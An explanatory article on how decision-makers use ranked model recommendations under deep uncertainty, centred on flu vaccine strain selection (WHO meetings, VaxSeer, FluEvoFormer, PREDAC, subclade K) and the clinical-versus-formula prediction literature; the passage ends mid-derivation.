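# How decision-makers use ranked AI model recommendations in high-stakes choices under deep uncertainty

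## Choosing from a ranked list before the outcome is known

A ranked recommendation is a list of options, ordered by a model's score, for the people who make or advise on a choice. A health agency might use one to compare candidate vaccines, or a government department might use one to compare suppliers. These people often have to commit lives or money well before events can show which option was best. The lead time is the interval between making the commitment and seeing its outcome. For seasonal flu vaccines it is at least several months, as *FluEvoFormer*, a 2026 paper on one forecasting model, notes. During those months, people can't tell a good ranking from a bad one.

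### From scores to an order

To build a ranking, a model gives each option a numerical score on a chosen target, and a sort then orders the options by score.

Huddleston, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2026 to February 2027*, built such a list for the meeting on the next northern-hemisphere flu vaccine. They ranked candidate viruses by "distance from the future", meaning how differently human antibodies would react to the candidate and to the viruses circulating up to a year later. A statistical model of virus sequences projected how common each emerging variant would become in each region. A second model, fitted to antibody measurements, estimated each mutation's effect, and they added up these effects to get the distance between a candidate and a variant. They then weighted each distance by the variant's projected frequency,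 averaged across regions, and listed the candidates with the smallest average distance first.

For H1N1, one of the flu subtypes in the vaccine, viruses from a single genetic group ranked first, at an average distance of 0.01 log2 units. The viruses ranked next were at 0.29 units and included the one already in the southern-hemisphere vaccine. One log2 unit is a doubling in the antibody measurement, so 0.29 units is a factor of about 1.2.

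### What sorting throws away

A committee that saw only the order of those viruses would learn which group came first but not the factor of 1.2. Ranking removes the size of each difference, so a near tie and a large gap produce the same list.

A ranked list also leaves out the errors in the scores. When Huddleston and colleagues ran the same calculation with antibodies from ferrets instead of people, it did not separate most of the recent candidates. Sorting those scores would still have produced a ranking, and a reader could not have told it from one with strong evidence behind it. The projections also assumed exponential growth over a whole year, and an error in that assumption would affect every score.

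A score for antigenic match also leaves out practical questions about producing the vaccine. Even a perfectly matched virus is no use if manufacturers can't grow it. Training slides on these meetings from the CDC, the US public health agency, include a review of which candidate viruses are available for each way of making vaccine, whether growing them in eggs or cells has introduced mutations, and which versions grow well.

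Many rankings order options by average outcome, which can conceal a choice about what to optimize. *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making* (2025) explains that the option with the best average outcome need not be the best one for each person. One alternative in that paper is to rank options by the share of people for whom each comes out best. Suppose treatment X beats treatment Y by one point for nine patients out of ten and loses by twenty points for the tenth. Ranking by average puts Y first, while ranking by share puts X first.

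### Predictions, rankings and recommendations

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, such as that one variant will cause half of next winter's infections. A ranking compares options on a measure that someone has built from predictions. In VaxSeer, a system for choosing flu vaccine strains, one part predicts how widely each strain will spread and another predicts how well a vaccine will neutralise it. According to MIT, the system combines these predictions into a coverage score that ranges from minus infinity to zero. Anyone can later check how widely a strain spread. The coverage score is useful for comparing vaccines, but it doesn't estimate the number of hospital admissions.

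A recommendation is a claim about what someone ought to do, so it depends on judgments about what the outcomes are worth and what the chooser can carry out. A committee can believe all of a model's predictions and still override it, that is, make a decision that differs from the model's recommendation.

Accurate predictions can also lead to the wrong choice if a summary merges outcomes that the chooser would want to keep apart. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a decision-maker who must either keep an old software system or deploy a new one. The possible results are worth 10 (exceeds the target), 9 (meets it), 5 (minor failure) and 0 (major failure). Their probabilities are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% for the old system, and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% for the new one. The old system has an expected value of 7.6 and the new one 7.45, so keeping the old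 system is better. But if the results are merged into "success" and "failure", each valued at the midpoint of its two parts, the old system gets 7.4 and the new one 7.75, so the new system looks better. The merged probabilities are correct, but they no longer show that four in five of the new system's failures are major.

### Advising, deciding and buying

Several bodies often share the work of choosing a vaccine or a supplier. An advisory committee is a group of experts that recommends a choice for another authority to make or adopt. For example, according to WHO (2026), the World Health Organization consults an advisory group of experts twice a year and then issues its own recommendations on what flu vaccines should contain. National regulators and drug companies use these recommendations to develop, license and produce the vaccines.

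The U.S. Code section *Establishment and purpose of advisory committees* limits these committees to giving advice, unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, and leaves the decision to the President or a federal official.

A public buyer is a government body that chooses among suppliers and signs the contract. The US government's purchasing rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). For competitive negotiated purchases, FAR *Subpart 15.3* (2026) makes the head of each agency responsible for choosing the supplier, but the contracting officer makes the choice unless the agency head appoints someone else. The FAR's *Source selection decision* lets that official use other people's analyses, but the decision must represent the official's own independent judgement, with the reasons in writing. This was the codified wording in January 2026. The rulebook is being rewritten,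 and interim texts have already replaced each of its parts, according to the law firm Schwabe in *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

An adviser can therefore follow the model's ranking by passing it on, whereas a buyer has to sign a contract.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech, "risk" means any chance of a bad result. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used the word only for chances that people can measure, and called the rest "uncertainty". Knight argued that a measurable chance is in effect not uncertain, because grouping enough cases turns it into a known cost. For example, a champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst in the cellar can treat the breakage as a cost of production, like labour.

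Knight sorted probabilities by where they come from. Anyone can calculate the probabilities for a perfect die from first principles, and an insurer can find the probability of a fire by counting past cases. A one-off business decision, such as whether to enlarge a factory, has too few similar cases to count, so the owner has only an estimate. Knight noticed that such owners also judge how far to trust their estimate, and that their action depends as much on this confidence as on the estimate. A ranked list alone conveys the estimate but not how much confidence to place in it.

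Deep uncertainty is a later and wider idea than Knight's, which concerned probabilities that nobody can measure. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, and the value of the possible outcomes. Because disagreement counts, a group of experts with incompatible models is in deep uncertainty even if every one of them is confident.

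The definition is broad, perhaps too broad. A decision with exactly known odds would qualify if the parties disagreed about how to weigh deaths among the old against deaths among the young. The label alone is therefore little help in choosing a method, and it is useful to identify exactly what knowledge or agreement is missing.

A lottery is the easy case because the rules of the draw define the model, the probabilities can be calculated, and the players agree that more money is better. With a million tickets and one prize, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. This is risk in Knight's sense, and several lotteries could be ranked correctly by their exact average payouts.

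A flu season is harder to classify. Flu returns every year, so there are past cases to count, but fewer than the volume of data suggests. *Mathematical AI Predicts 40% and 57% Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (2026) draws on 1,226 historical virus sequences but has only 26 observations from 13 seasons, because each observation needs a published estimate of how well the vaccine worked against one type of virus in one season. Even short-range forecasts can be wide. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) gave a likely range of 4,100 to 24,000 admissions for the week ending 28 February, nearly a sixfold spread less than three weeks ahead, and warned that such forecasts may miss rapid changes. Probabilities for a flu season are therefore based on past data, but they are much less certain than an insurer's fire tables. Where human and ferret antibodies give different results,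 experts may also disagree about the model itself, which adds some deep uncertainty.

*The Road to Readiness*, a 2026 commentary on vaccines against H5 bird flu, describes choosing a vaccine strain before any H5 pandemic exists. The choice depends on which candidate virus will be available in time for production, the risk of missing the chance to respond to an outbreak, and the threat to public health. There are no past H5 pandemics from which to calculate the odds that the virus will start to spread easily between people, or to tell which version would do so. Experts can disagree about how the virus will evolve, and governments can disagree about how much a vaccine is worth if it may never be needed. The choice therefore meets all three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty. A model could still score and rank the candidates to two decimal places, and the list would look just like the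 one for lotteries.

### A small worked example

Suppose a committee must choose one of three candidate vaccines before it knows which of three virus variants will dominate the coming season. The hypothetical figures below are the percentages of vaccinated people each candidate would protect, depending on which variant dominates.

| | First future | Second future | Third future | Expected value |
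|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Candidate A | 60 | 20 | 10 | 47 |
| Candidate B | 45 | 40 | 25 | 42 |
| Candidate C | 30 | 35 | 35 | 31.5 |

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each future weighted by its probability. For A, this is 0.7 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 47. The same calculation gives 42 for B and 31.5 for C, so the ranking is A, B, C. The ranking doesn't show that A is the best candidate in one future and the worst in the other two, or that C protects at least 30% of people in every future.

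A stays first only while the probability of the first future is above 55%; the model's estimate is 70%. This threshold assumes that the second future remains twice as likely as the third, as in the model. If *p* is the probability of the first future, A's expected value is 60*p* + 16.7(1 − *p*), where 16.7 is the average of 20 and 10 weighted two to one. B's is 45*p* + 35(1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 0.55. Below about 38%, A also falls behind C and drops to last place. The two-to-one split matters much less, because A's threshold for first place stays between 50% and 57% however the remaining probability is divided.

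The model can therefore overstate the chance of the first future by up to 15 percentage points without changing which option ranks first. That margin is wide if the 0.7 comes from thousands of similar cases, but narrow if it comes from 26 observations or from an expert's estimate of something that has never happened.

### Three positions on what to do with the list

The committee could follow the ranking and choose A if it thinks the model's order is the best summary of the evidence anyone has. It could instead treat the ranking as one input to expert judgement, considering A first but choosing differently if it has information missing from the model. It could also choose a robust option, which does acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is best in none. That would be B if the committee compares options by regret (how far each falls short of the best option in each future), or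 C if it compares them by their worst case.

*FluEvoFormer* favours expert judgement, saying that models of its kind should "support, rather than replace" laboratory work and public health decisions. Lempert and colleagues favour robust options. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that advice built on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction to the approach from RAND, the research institute that published both works, also blames "predict-then-act" methods for overconfidence among experts. Someone who favours following the ranking can reply that choosing B also relies on an assumption about how likely each future is. If the aim is to protect as many people as possible on average, choosing B over A makes sense only if the first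 future has a probability below about 55%, whether or not the committee estimates that probability.

Much of this disagreement depends on facts. If a ranking's order often changes when the data change slightly, A's lead over B deserves little weight. Experts should have room to override a model if they usually do better than it when they depart from it, but very little if they usually do worse. The way someone displays the risk may also influence the choice before discussion starts. A committee that can order some of A and some of B now, and more later, has an easier problem than one that must order everything at once. If the choice turns out badly, the blame may fall on the adviser who forwarded the list, the official who adopted it or the buyer who signed, so each has reason to think about that beforehand.

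## How ranked forecasts enter the choice of flu vaccine strains

WHO meets every February to recommend which viruses the northern hemisphere's next flu vaccines should contain, and every September to do the same for the southern hemisphere. It usually recommends one virus from each of two influenza A subtypes, H1N1 and H3N2, and one influenza B virus. Modelling groups supply forecasts for each meeting, and a flu season follows each decision.

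### Who meets and what they look at

WHO invites to its meetings people from its Collaborating Centres, which analyse flu viruses in depth, and its Essential Regulatory Laboratories. It also invites people from national flu centres, laboratories that specialise in H5 bird flu, a centre for modelling how infectious diseases evolve and a network on animal flu. Only some of those attending formally give advice. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), the report of the February 2026 meeting, lists nine advisers, each representing a Collaborating Centre or a regulatory laboratory. Four of them declared interests, mostly research funding for their units from vaccine makers or the industry's trade body. WHO concluded that they could serve as long as everyone present knew about these interests.

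The evidence starts with surveillance of which subtypes are making people ill and where. Genetic sequences then show which branches of each subtype are spreading. Virologists call a large branch a clade and a smaller one a subclade.

A new branch is a problem for a vaccine only if existing antibodies work poorly against it, so the advisers also look at antibody tests. In the standard test, laboratory staff infect a ferret with one virus, collect its blood serum, and mix increasingly diluted serum with another virus and red blood cells. The titre is the greatest dilution at which the serum still stops the virus from attaching to the cells, so a titre of 320 means the serum still works when diluted 320-fold. Comparisons are clean because each ferret has been infected with only one flu virus, but most adults carry antibodies from many infections and vaccinations, so the advisers also see results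 from human serum. For February 2026, these came from 15 sets of serum from vaccinated children, adults and older adults. A research network also gives WHO confidential estimates of how well current vaccines are working.

WHO's published reasons for its February choice cover circulation, genetics and antibody tests. Forecasts come up only in the acknowledgements, where WHO thanks "modelling groups for virus fitness forecasting", so an outsider can't tell how much a ranking influenced the advisers. Forecasters and advisers also talk to each other. Huddleston and colleagues thank Rebecca Kondor, one of the nine advisers, for suggestions about the direction of their analysis.

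### Why the choice comes early and who acts on it

Manufacturers need at least six months to prepare flu shots for late summer or early autumn, according to *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. Estimates of the full interval are longer, with strains chosen about nine months before the season according to *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution*, and 8 to 12 months before people encounter the viruses according to Fred Hutch's *A new high-throughput method for flu vaccine strain selection* (2026). *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) found that the delay makes forecasts for H3N2 less accurate.

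WHO's recommendation is not binding, and national or regional authorities approve what goes into the vaccines used in each country. In the European Union, an expert group at the European Medicines Agency met to make its own strain recommendations after considering WHO's surveillance information. The agency published them as *EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition for the season 2026/2027* (2026) on 26 March, a month after WHO's.

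The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally followed WHO's strain recommendations, usually after a public meeting of its vaccine advisory committee. In 2025 the FDA cancelled the committee's March meeting, consulted government experts instead, and chose the same strains as WHO. For 2026 it scheduled a committee meeting for 12 March. By then the United States had left WHO, but CIDRAP noted that CDC scientists were due to join WHO's February meeting by video.

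A ranked list can therefore pass through WHO's advisers, WHO, a regulator's advisers and the regulator before a manufacturer acts on it. The 2025 episode showed that an agency can remove one of those steps at short notice without necessarily changing the strains chosen.

### Building the February 2026 ranking

The ranking by Huddleston and colleagues combines a forecast of which variants will spread with an estimate of how differently antibodies react to each.

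The forecast comes from a multinomial logistic regression, a standard method for modelling shares that must add up to one. For each region, the researchers count how many virus sequences belong to each variant in every 14-day interval. They then fit this formula:

share of variant *i* at time *t* = *p<sub>i</sub>* exp(*f<sub>i</sub>t*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>* exp(*f<sub>j</sub>t*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the variant's starting share, *f<sub>i</sub>* is its growth rate, and the sum runs over all variants. The formula implies that the ratio of any two variants' shares changes by a constant factor every fortnight throughout the forecast.

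Small errors in that factor compound over a year. Suppose a new variant makes up 10% of viruses today and has a single rival. If its ratio to the rival grows by 10% a fortnight, it will make up 57% of viruses after 26 fortnights. If the ratio grows by 20% a fortnight, it will make up 93%. A few months of patchy sampling may not be enough to tell these growth rates apart. Huddleston and colleagues warn that their sequences come from a shared database that may not represent the viruses in circulation.

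For antibodies, the researchers used measurements from Jesse Bloom's laboratory at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, which tested serum from 302 people against 91 recent H3N2 and H1N1 viruses. The serum was collected at four sites between July and November 2025, and the ranking used the 243 samples that weren't collected after vaccination. Because nobody can test every pair of viruses, a second model estimates the missing measurements. It treats the logarithm of a titre as a sum, with one term for each amino-acid difference between two viruses, one for the serum and one for the virus. This assumes that each mutation's effect doesn't depend on which others are present.

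The last step averages a candidate's distances from the variants, weighted by each variant's projected share. If a candidate is at distance 0 from a variant with a projected share of 80%, and 1.5 log2 units from a variant with the other 20%, its score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Each region apparently has equal weight in the final average, so a surge in Oceania would count as much as one in China. This weighting is a choice about whose infections matter, and readers can't see it in the final ranking.

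The two halves of the calculation can conflict. One H1N1 mutation, 155E, reduced antibody titres in both people and ferrets, but viruses carrying it had one of the lowest growth rates, so escaping antibodies evidently isn't enough for a virus to spread.

The choice between human and ferret serum also matters, and neither is always better. In February, human antibodies tracked the growth of H1N1 variants better than ferret antibodies did. Five months earlier, ferret antibodies had done better for J.2.4, a fast-growing H3N2 group. *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for September 2025 to September 2026* (Huddleston, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported that ferret antibodies showed a clear change in that group, while human antibodies showed little.

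### The rankings beside WHO's choices

The September 2025 ranking used the same method, so the table compares two meetings. It shows the human-antibody rankings beside the viruses WHO recommended for vaccines not grown in eggs. The September choices come from WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025).

| Meeting | Component | Closest to the predicted future | WHO's choice |
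|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | H1N1 | D.3.1 viruses with mutation 113K, such as A/Colorado/218/2024 | A/Missouri/11/2025 |
| September 2025 | H3N2 | J.2.4 viruses, such as A/Sydney/1359/2024 | A/Sydney/1359/2024 |
| September 2025 | B | Several, including B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 | B/Austria/1359417/2021 |
| February 2026 | H1N1 | D.3.1.1 viruses, such as A/Michigan/103/2025 | A/Missouri/11/2025 |
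| February 2026 | H3N2 | Subclade K viruses, such as A/Darwin/1415/2025 | A/Darwin/1415/2025 |
| February 2026 | B | No ranking | B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 |

WHO chose a strain from the ranking's top group both times for H3N2, but never for any other type of flu virus. Even the H3N2 match in February is weak evidence that the ranking influenced WHO's choice, because the ferret tests alone supported the same choice. Antibodies raised against the H3N2 virus in that winter's egg-based vaccines had a titre of 320 against that virus, but 40 or less against every subclade K virus that WHO listed. Antibodies raised against A/Darwin/1415/2025 had titres of 320 to 1,280 against the recent K viruses.

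The scores also leave little doubt about that choice. K viruses were 0.11 log2 units from the predicted future, compared with 0.51 for the virus in the 2026 southern vaccine and 1.21 (a factor of about 2.3) for the one in the 2025–26 northern vaccine.

For H1N1, WHO chose differently from the ranking in February. It picked A/Missouri/11/2025, a virus from the second group at 0.29 units, when viruses at 0.01 were on the list. The gap was small by the model's own measure, about a seventh of the two log2 units, or fourfold change in titre, that virologists commonly treat as a significant antigenic difference. WHO doesn't explain its preference, but it reports that ferret antibodies to this virus reacted well with recent viruses from both main H1N1 clades. The virus was also already in the southern vaccine, so keeping it would have spared manufacturers a change.

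No distance score includes the mutations that viruses pick up when grown in eggs, and these limited the choice of influenza B strain. Viruses from one B group, C.3.1, were increasing in North America and eastern Asia, and antibodies from the existing vaccine reacted poorly with them. But every available egg-grown virus from that group and its close relatives had mutations that removed a possible attachment site for a sugar molecule. Ferret antibodies raised against these egg-grown viruses worked less well on the circulating ones. WHO still recommended one of the egg-grown viruses for egg-based vaccines, and recommended a better-matched virus, B/Pennsylvania/14/2025, for the other kinds.

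Some modellers are trying to include ease of production in the score. *MAIVeSS* describes a machine-learning system that selects viruses for both antigenic match and high yield. Its developers confirmed in the laboratory that their H1N1 candidates grew well in cells and eggs.

In September 2026, WHO kept its February choices when it recommended viruses for the 2027 southern hemisphere season, according to CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots*.

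### Models that beat WHO on past seasons

Two meetings are far too few to tell whether WHO would do better by following a ranking. Several groups have therefore tested models retrospectively, scoring them on past seasons whose outcomes they already knew when they designed the tests.

VaxSeer, from MIT, is the best known of these models. It uses a protein language model, a neural network trained on protein sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. The network learns how combinations of mutations affect a strain's growth, even when their effects don't simply add up. Differential equations then simulate how strains compete over time, and a separate network predicts the result of the red-blood-cell test for each pairing of vaccine and virus. The resulting coverage score is in effect a negative distance, so zero would be a perfect match.

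The researchers compared VaxSeer's choices with WHO's over ten seasons, using data on which strains circulated and laboratory measurements of how well the vaccine strains matched them. For H3N2, VaxSeer did better in nine seasons. For H1N1, MIT says that it "outperformed or matched" WHO in six, and WHO did better in the other four. In the 2016 season, VaxSeer picked a strain that WHO didn't choose until a year later.

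The H3N2 result is hard to explain by luck. If the model and WHO were equally good and the seasons were independent, the model would have only about a 1% chance of winning at least nine seasons out of ten. It would have about a 38% chance of winning at least six, so the H1N1 result is very weak evidence that the model is better.

Papers on newer models report similar results. *FluEvoFormer* did better than WHO in nine of ten H3N2 seasons and seven of ten H1N1 seasons. It uses the same surface protein as VaxSeer and adds a second, neuraminidase. It also lowers a candidate's score when the predictions behind it are uncertain, and adjusts the scores so that a candidate can't come first by matching only one clade.

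FluEvoFormer's published averages show that its wins were narrow, which a count of seasons won does not reveal. For H3N2, on a normalised scale where higher is better, relying on whichever virus dominated last season scored 0.600. WHO's choices did better, averaging about 0.624. A plain combination of predicted spread and predicted match scored 0.654, and the full FluEvoFormer scored 0.667, so this combination accounts for about 70% of the model's lead over WHO. For H1N1, the average gain was only 0.020.

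*VirPLM* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) scored each H3N2 candidate by its coverage rate, the share of circulating viruses within two log2 units of it. The model's choices had higher coverage than WHO's in most seasons, with a large lead in 2014–15, a season known for a bad mismatch. Where laboratory measurements were missing, the researchers filled in the distances with a later version of the same model, so part of the scoring relied on the method under test.

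The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose the first is 1.9 units from every circulating virus, while the second matches 70% of them perfectly and is 3 units from the rest. The first has the higher coverage rate (100% versus 70%), but the second has the lower average distance (0.9 versus 1.9 units).

None of these groups proposes to replace the committee. Wenxian Shi, VaxSeer's lead author, says that such tools could "help health officials make better, faster decisions", and Li and colleagues call their results complementary evidence. The abstract of the VaxSeer paper, *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* (2025), makes a slightly stronger claim, citing the method's promise "to drive the vaccine selection process". MIT lists factors the model leaves out, including people's immune history, manufacturing limits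 and dose levels, all of which a committee has to deal with.

### PREDAC's record since 2013

PREDAC, a Chinese system for H3N2, has an unusually long record of prospective tests, which score recommendations fixed before the outcome was known. *Evaluating the performance of the PREDAC method in flu vaccine recommendations* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 19 recommendations that PREDAC's developers made between 2013 and 2023.

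PREDAC is simpler than the newer models. Its classifier uses 12 physical and chemical features of the main surface protein to predict whether antibodies would treat two viruses as alike. The system links similar viruses into a network and divides the network into clusters. The developers' fixed rule is to recommend a virus from a new cluster if the cluster has grown for three months and now makes up more than 15% of viruses, and otherwise to keep the previous strain.

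PREDAC's recommended strain had the same antigenic type as the strain that went on to dominate in six cases and a similar type in another six, for a total of 12 out of 19, or 63%. WHO's choices were the same or similar in 12 out of 21 seasons, or 57%. The difference means little, because PREDAC made no recommendations in 2021 due to the COVID-19 pandemic, and two misses that year would have made the rates equal. Peng and colleagues also conclude that the two performed comparably. The two groups overlap, since one of those colleagues, Dayan Wang, was among WHO's nine advisers in February 2026.

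Better clustering couldn't have prevented most of PREDAC's misses. In six of the seven, the developers had few or no sequences of the future dominant strain when they made their recommendation. In September 2022, for example, one cluster had dominated for six months, and its successor only began circulating the following February. Reporting delays made the shortage worse. The median gap between isolating a virus and submitting its sequence to the main database was 90 days, so the database had the fewest sequences from the most recent months, which matter most for a forecast.

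The developers also departed from their own rule at least twice. In September 2017 they chose a growing cluster that had passed 10%, short of the required 15%. In February 2023 they recommended a cluster that had shrunk for two months, because they thought the dominant one had lasted too long to survive. Both recommendations were wrong, though the supposed new cluster in 2023 turned out to be part of the old one, so departing from the rule that time probably changed little. PREDAC's record therefore partly reflects its developers' judgment as well as the model. Other fields offer better evidence on whether such departures usually help.

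### Why the two kinds of test give different results

VaxSeer outperformed WHO in nine of ten H3N2 seasons, while PREDAC did about as well as WHO. Newer methods may be better, but the tests also differ in ways that would produce such a gap even between equally good models.

One difference between the tests is how they scored strains. In PREDAC's test, any strain that resembled the dominant virus counted as a success, so two reasonable choices could both succeed. In VaxSeer's test, the closer strain won the season, even if the difference was slight. A model whose choices were usually a little closer than WHO's, but seldom much closer, could win nine seasons on VaxSeer's test and tie with WHO on PREDAC's.

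Retrospective tests may also give a model data that nobody had at the time. Li and colleagues describe training on data collected before each target season. But with a 90-day median delay, many sequences collected before a February meeting would have reached the database only after it. A test that selects sequences by collection date lets the model use these sequences, which WHO's advisers did not have when they chose. Li and colleagues also started from a protein language model trained on a large general collection of proteins, which could include flu viruses from the seasons later used as tests.

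Hindsight can also influence a model's design. Researchers who build a model today know that the 2014–15 vaccine was a mismatch, and they can try several scoring rules and network designs before they publish one. Strict cutoff dates keep future data out of the training, but they don't prevent researchers' knowledge of past seasons from affecting these design choices.

The obvious remedy is to publish recommendations in advance and then compare them with the viruses that circulate. The developers of beth-1, a model that forecasts individual mutations, have partly done this. *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations* reports that in prospective checks, the strains selected using beth-1 matched circulating viruses as well as or better than the current vaccine did, both genetically and in tests on immunised mice. This is stronger evidence than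 another retrospective success, although mice, like ferrets, lack people's history of exposure to flu.

### Subclade K

In the winter of 2025–26, the proxies could be checked against results in people. WHO had chosen the strains for the northern hemisphere vaccine in February 2025, including an H3N2 strain from a group called J.2. By September, a descendant of that group, which virologists later named subclade K, was spreading fast. It had several new mutations at sites where they could affect how antibodies bind to the virus.

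In their September report, Huddleston and colleagues predicted that the K group of H3N2 viruses would keep expanding over the following year. Their model didn't project it becoming dominant in Africa or South America, but they attributed this to a shortage of samples there and said they expected it to spread widely. By February 2026, WHO was reporting that K viruses were in every region and were the dominant H3N2 group in many countries.

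The forecast could do little for either hemisphere's vaccine. Manufacturers had already made and shipped the northern shots when researchers first reported the variant in October, according to CIDRAP. For the 2026 southern season, Danuta Skowronski, a flu researcher at the British Columbia Centre for Disease Control, said that K had appeared too recently to be included. J.2.4 viruses, which are close relatives of K, led the September ranking, and WHO chose from among them. Even when a model correctly predicts which virus will spread, there may be no good vaccine candidate for it to rank first.

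The laboratory results looked bad. In September, the ferret model's estimated effects for K's main mutations added up to about 3.1 log2 units, roughly a ninefold change in titre. The human tests at that time had included no K viruses, so they couldn't confirm or contradict this estimate. By February, ferret titres published by WHO were at least eight times lower for K than for the vaccine virus. Many scientists feared that the vaccine would be useless.

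The mismatch looked smaller with human antibodies than with ferret antibodies, but it was still a concern. The February ranking put the old vaccine virus about 2.3-fold away from a predicted future virus population made up largely of K viruses. That figure isn't exactly comparable with the ferret figures, because it is a model's weighted average and they come from individual tests. WHO also found that vaccinated people's antibodies worked significantly less well against many recent H3N2 viruses.

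Interim Canadian estimates of actual protection in February 2026 showed that vaccination reduced the risk of an outpatient visit for H3N2 illness by 40%, and by 37% for subclade K. Skowronski said that this wasn't much lower than in earlier H3N2 years. It is also close to normal for flu vaccines. *Influenza vaccine strain selection with an AI-based evolutionary and antigenicity model* cites CDC estimates that US flu vaccines reduced the risk of outpatient illness by less than 40% on average from 2012 to 2021.

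The same study estimated effectiveness against H1N1 at 31%. In ferret tests, the vaccine's H1N1 component had reacted well with recent viruses and was the better match of the two. Ranking the components by those tests would have predicted more protection against H1N1 than against K, but the estimate for H1N1 was six percentage points lower. These were interim figures, and the gap could be chance. Protection also depends on people's age, their past infections and the type of vaccine, which an antigenic score doesn't include.

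### From distance to protection

The scores do carry some information about protection. FluEvoFormer's predicted score had a correlation of 0.87 with CDC's effectiveness estimates across past seasons, and VaxSeer's score reportedly also showed a strong correlation.

But a committee needs to compare candidates within one season, and these correlations can't be used to test such comparisons, because effectiveness estimates exist only for vaccines that people received. When VaxSeer "beats" WHO in a past season, its strain has a better laboratory match, but nobody knows how many more illnesses it would have prevented. Nobody knows how much the mismatch with subclade K reduced effectiveness either, because no one received a vaccine containing a K virus that winter, and so there is no estimate to compare with the 37%.

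The table in the worked example with candidates A, B and C gives the percentage of people that each candidate would protect in each future. A real committee has only antigenic distances for those nine cells. After the season, it can check how well people were protected in only one cell, the one for the vaccine it chose and the variant that spread.

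## The case for following the ranking

The argument for choosing candidate A because it tops the list comes from research comparing expert judgement with simple formulas. The psychologist Paul Meehl began this work in the 1950s, Robyn Dawes extended it in the 1970s, and Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a related argument in their 2021 book *Noise*. A formula gives the same facts the same weight every time, while people judging the same case differ from one another and from their own earlier judgements. When researchers have scored both, formulas have usually done at least as well as experts. A committee should therefore follow the list unless it learns a rare fact that settles the matter.

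The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue, more boldly than most, that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and sometimes to follow a formula that a clever eight-year-old could work out.

### Scoring experts against formulas

Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of turning the same facts into a prediction. Clinicians usually think the facts over, alone or in a meeting, but they could instead put them into a formula or table. These facts can include a psychiatrist's impressions, as long as someone records them as ratings.

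Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians with a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in all of them, after correcting one result that Meehl had first scored for the clinicians. In the oldest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favourable factors each Illinois parolee had. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 factors committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole, but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

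In a 1943 study, college counsellors had more information than a formula but didn't predict students' grades any better. The counsellors had an interview, several psychological tests and an eight-page form to go on. The formula used only school grades and an aptitude test, and it did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical methods, meaning any fixed procedure that always turns the same inputs into the same output, were about 10% more accurate on average. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that mechanical methods did better in 63 of the studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Under other ways of analysing the data, clinicians were clearly better in up to 16%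 of studies. No study gave the mechanical method more information than the clinicians, and most gave it less. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where clinicians reliably do better.

Nearly half of the studies were therefore ties. Grove and Meehl count these in the formula's favor because it is usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Cost is a weak reason to prefer the formula when choosing a vaccine that millions of people will receive, because the expense of a meeting is trivial compared with the harm from a bad choice.

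### Why inconsistency costs accuracy

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be the same. Econlib's *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, a review of their book, describes a 1977 survey in which 47 judges recommended widely different sentences, up to five years, for the same burglary. A single judge's sentences also vary. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) reports that mood, fatigue and even the weather have small but detectable effects on sentencing.

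A little algebra shows what this variation costs. Take a group of cases that look identical on paper, and let *q* be the share in which some event follows. Score each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster's probabilities have mean *m* and variance *v*, and they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, the average penalty is:

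*q*(1 − *q*) + (*m* − *q*)² + *v*

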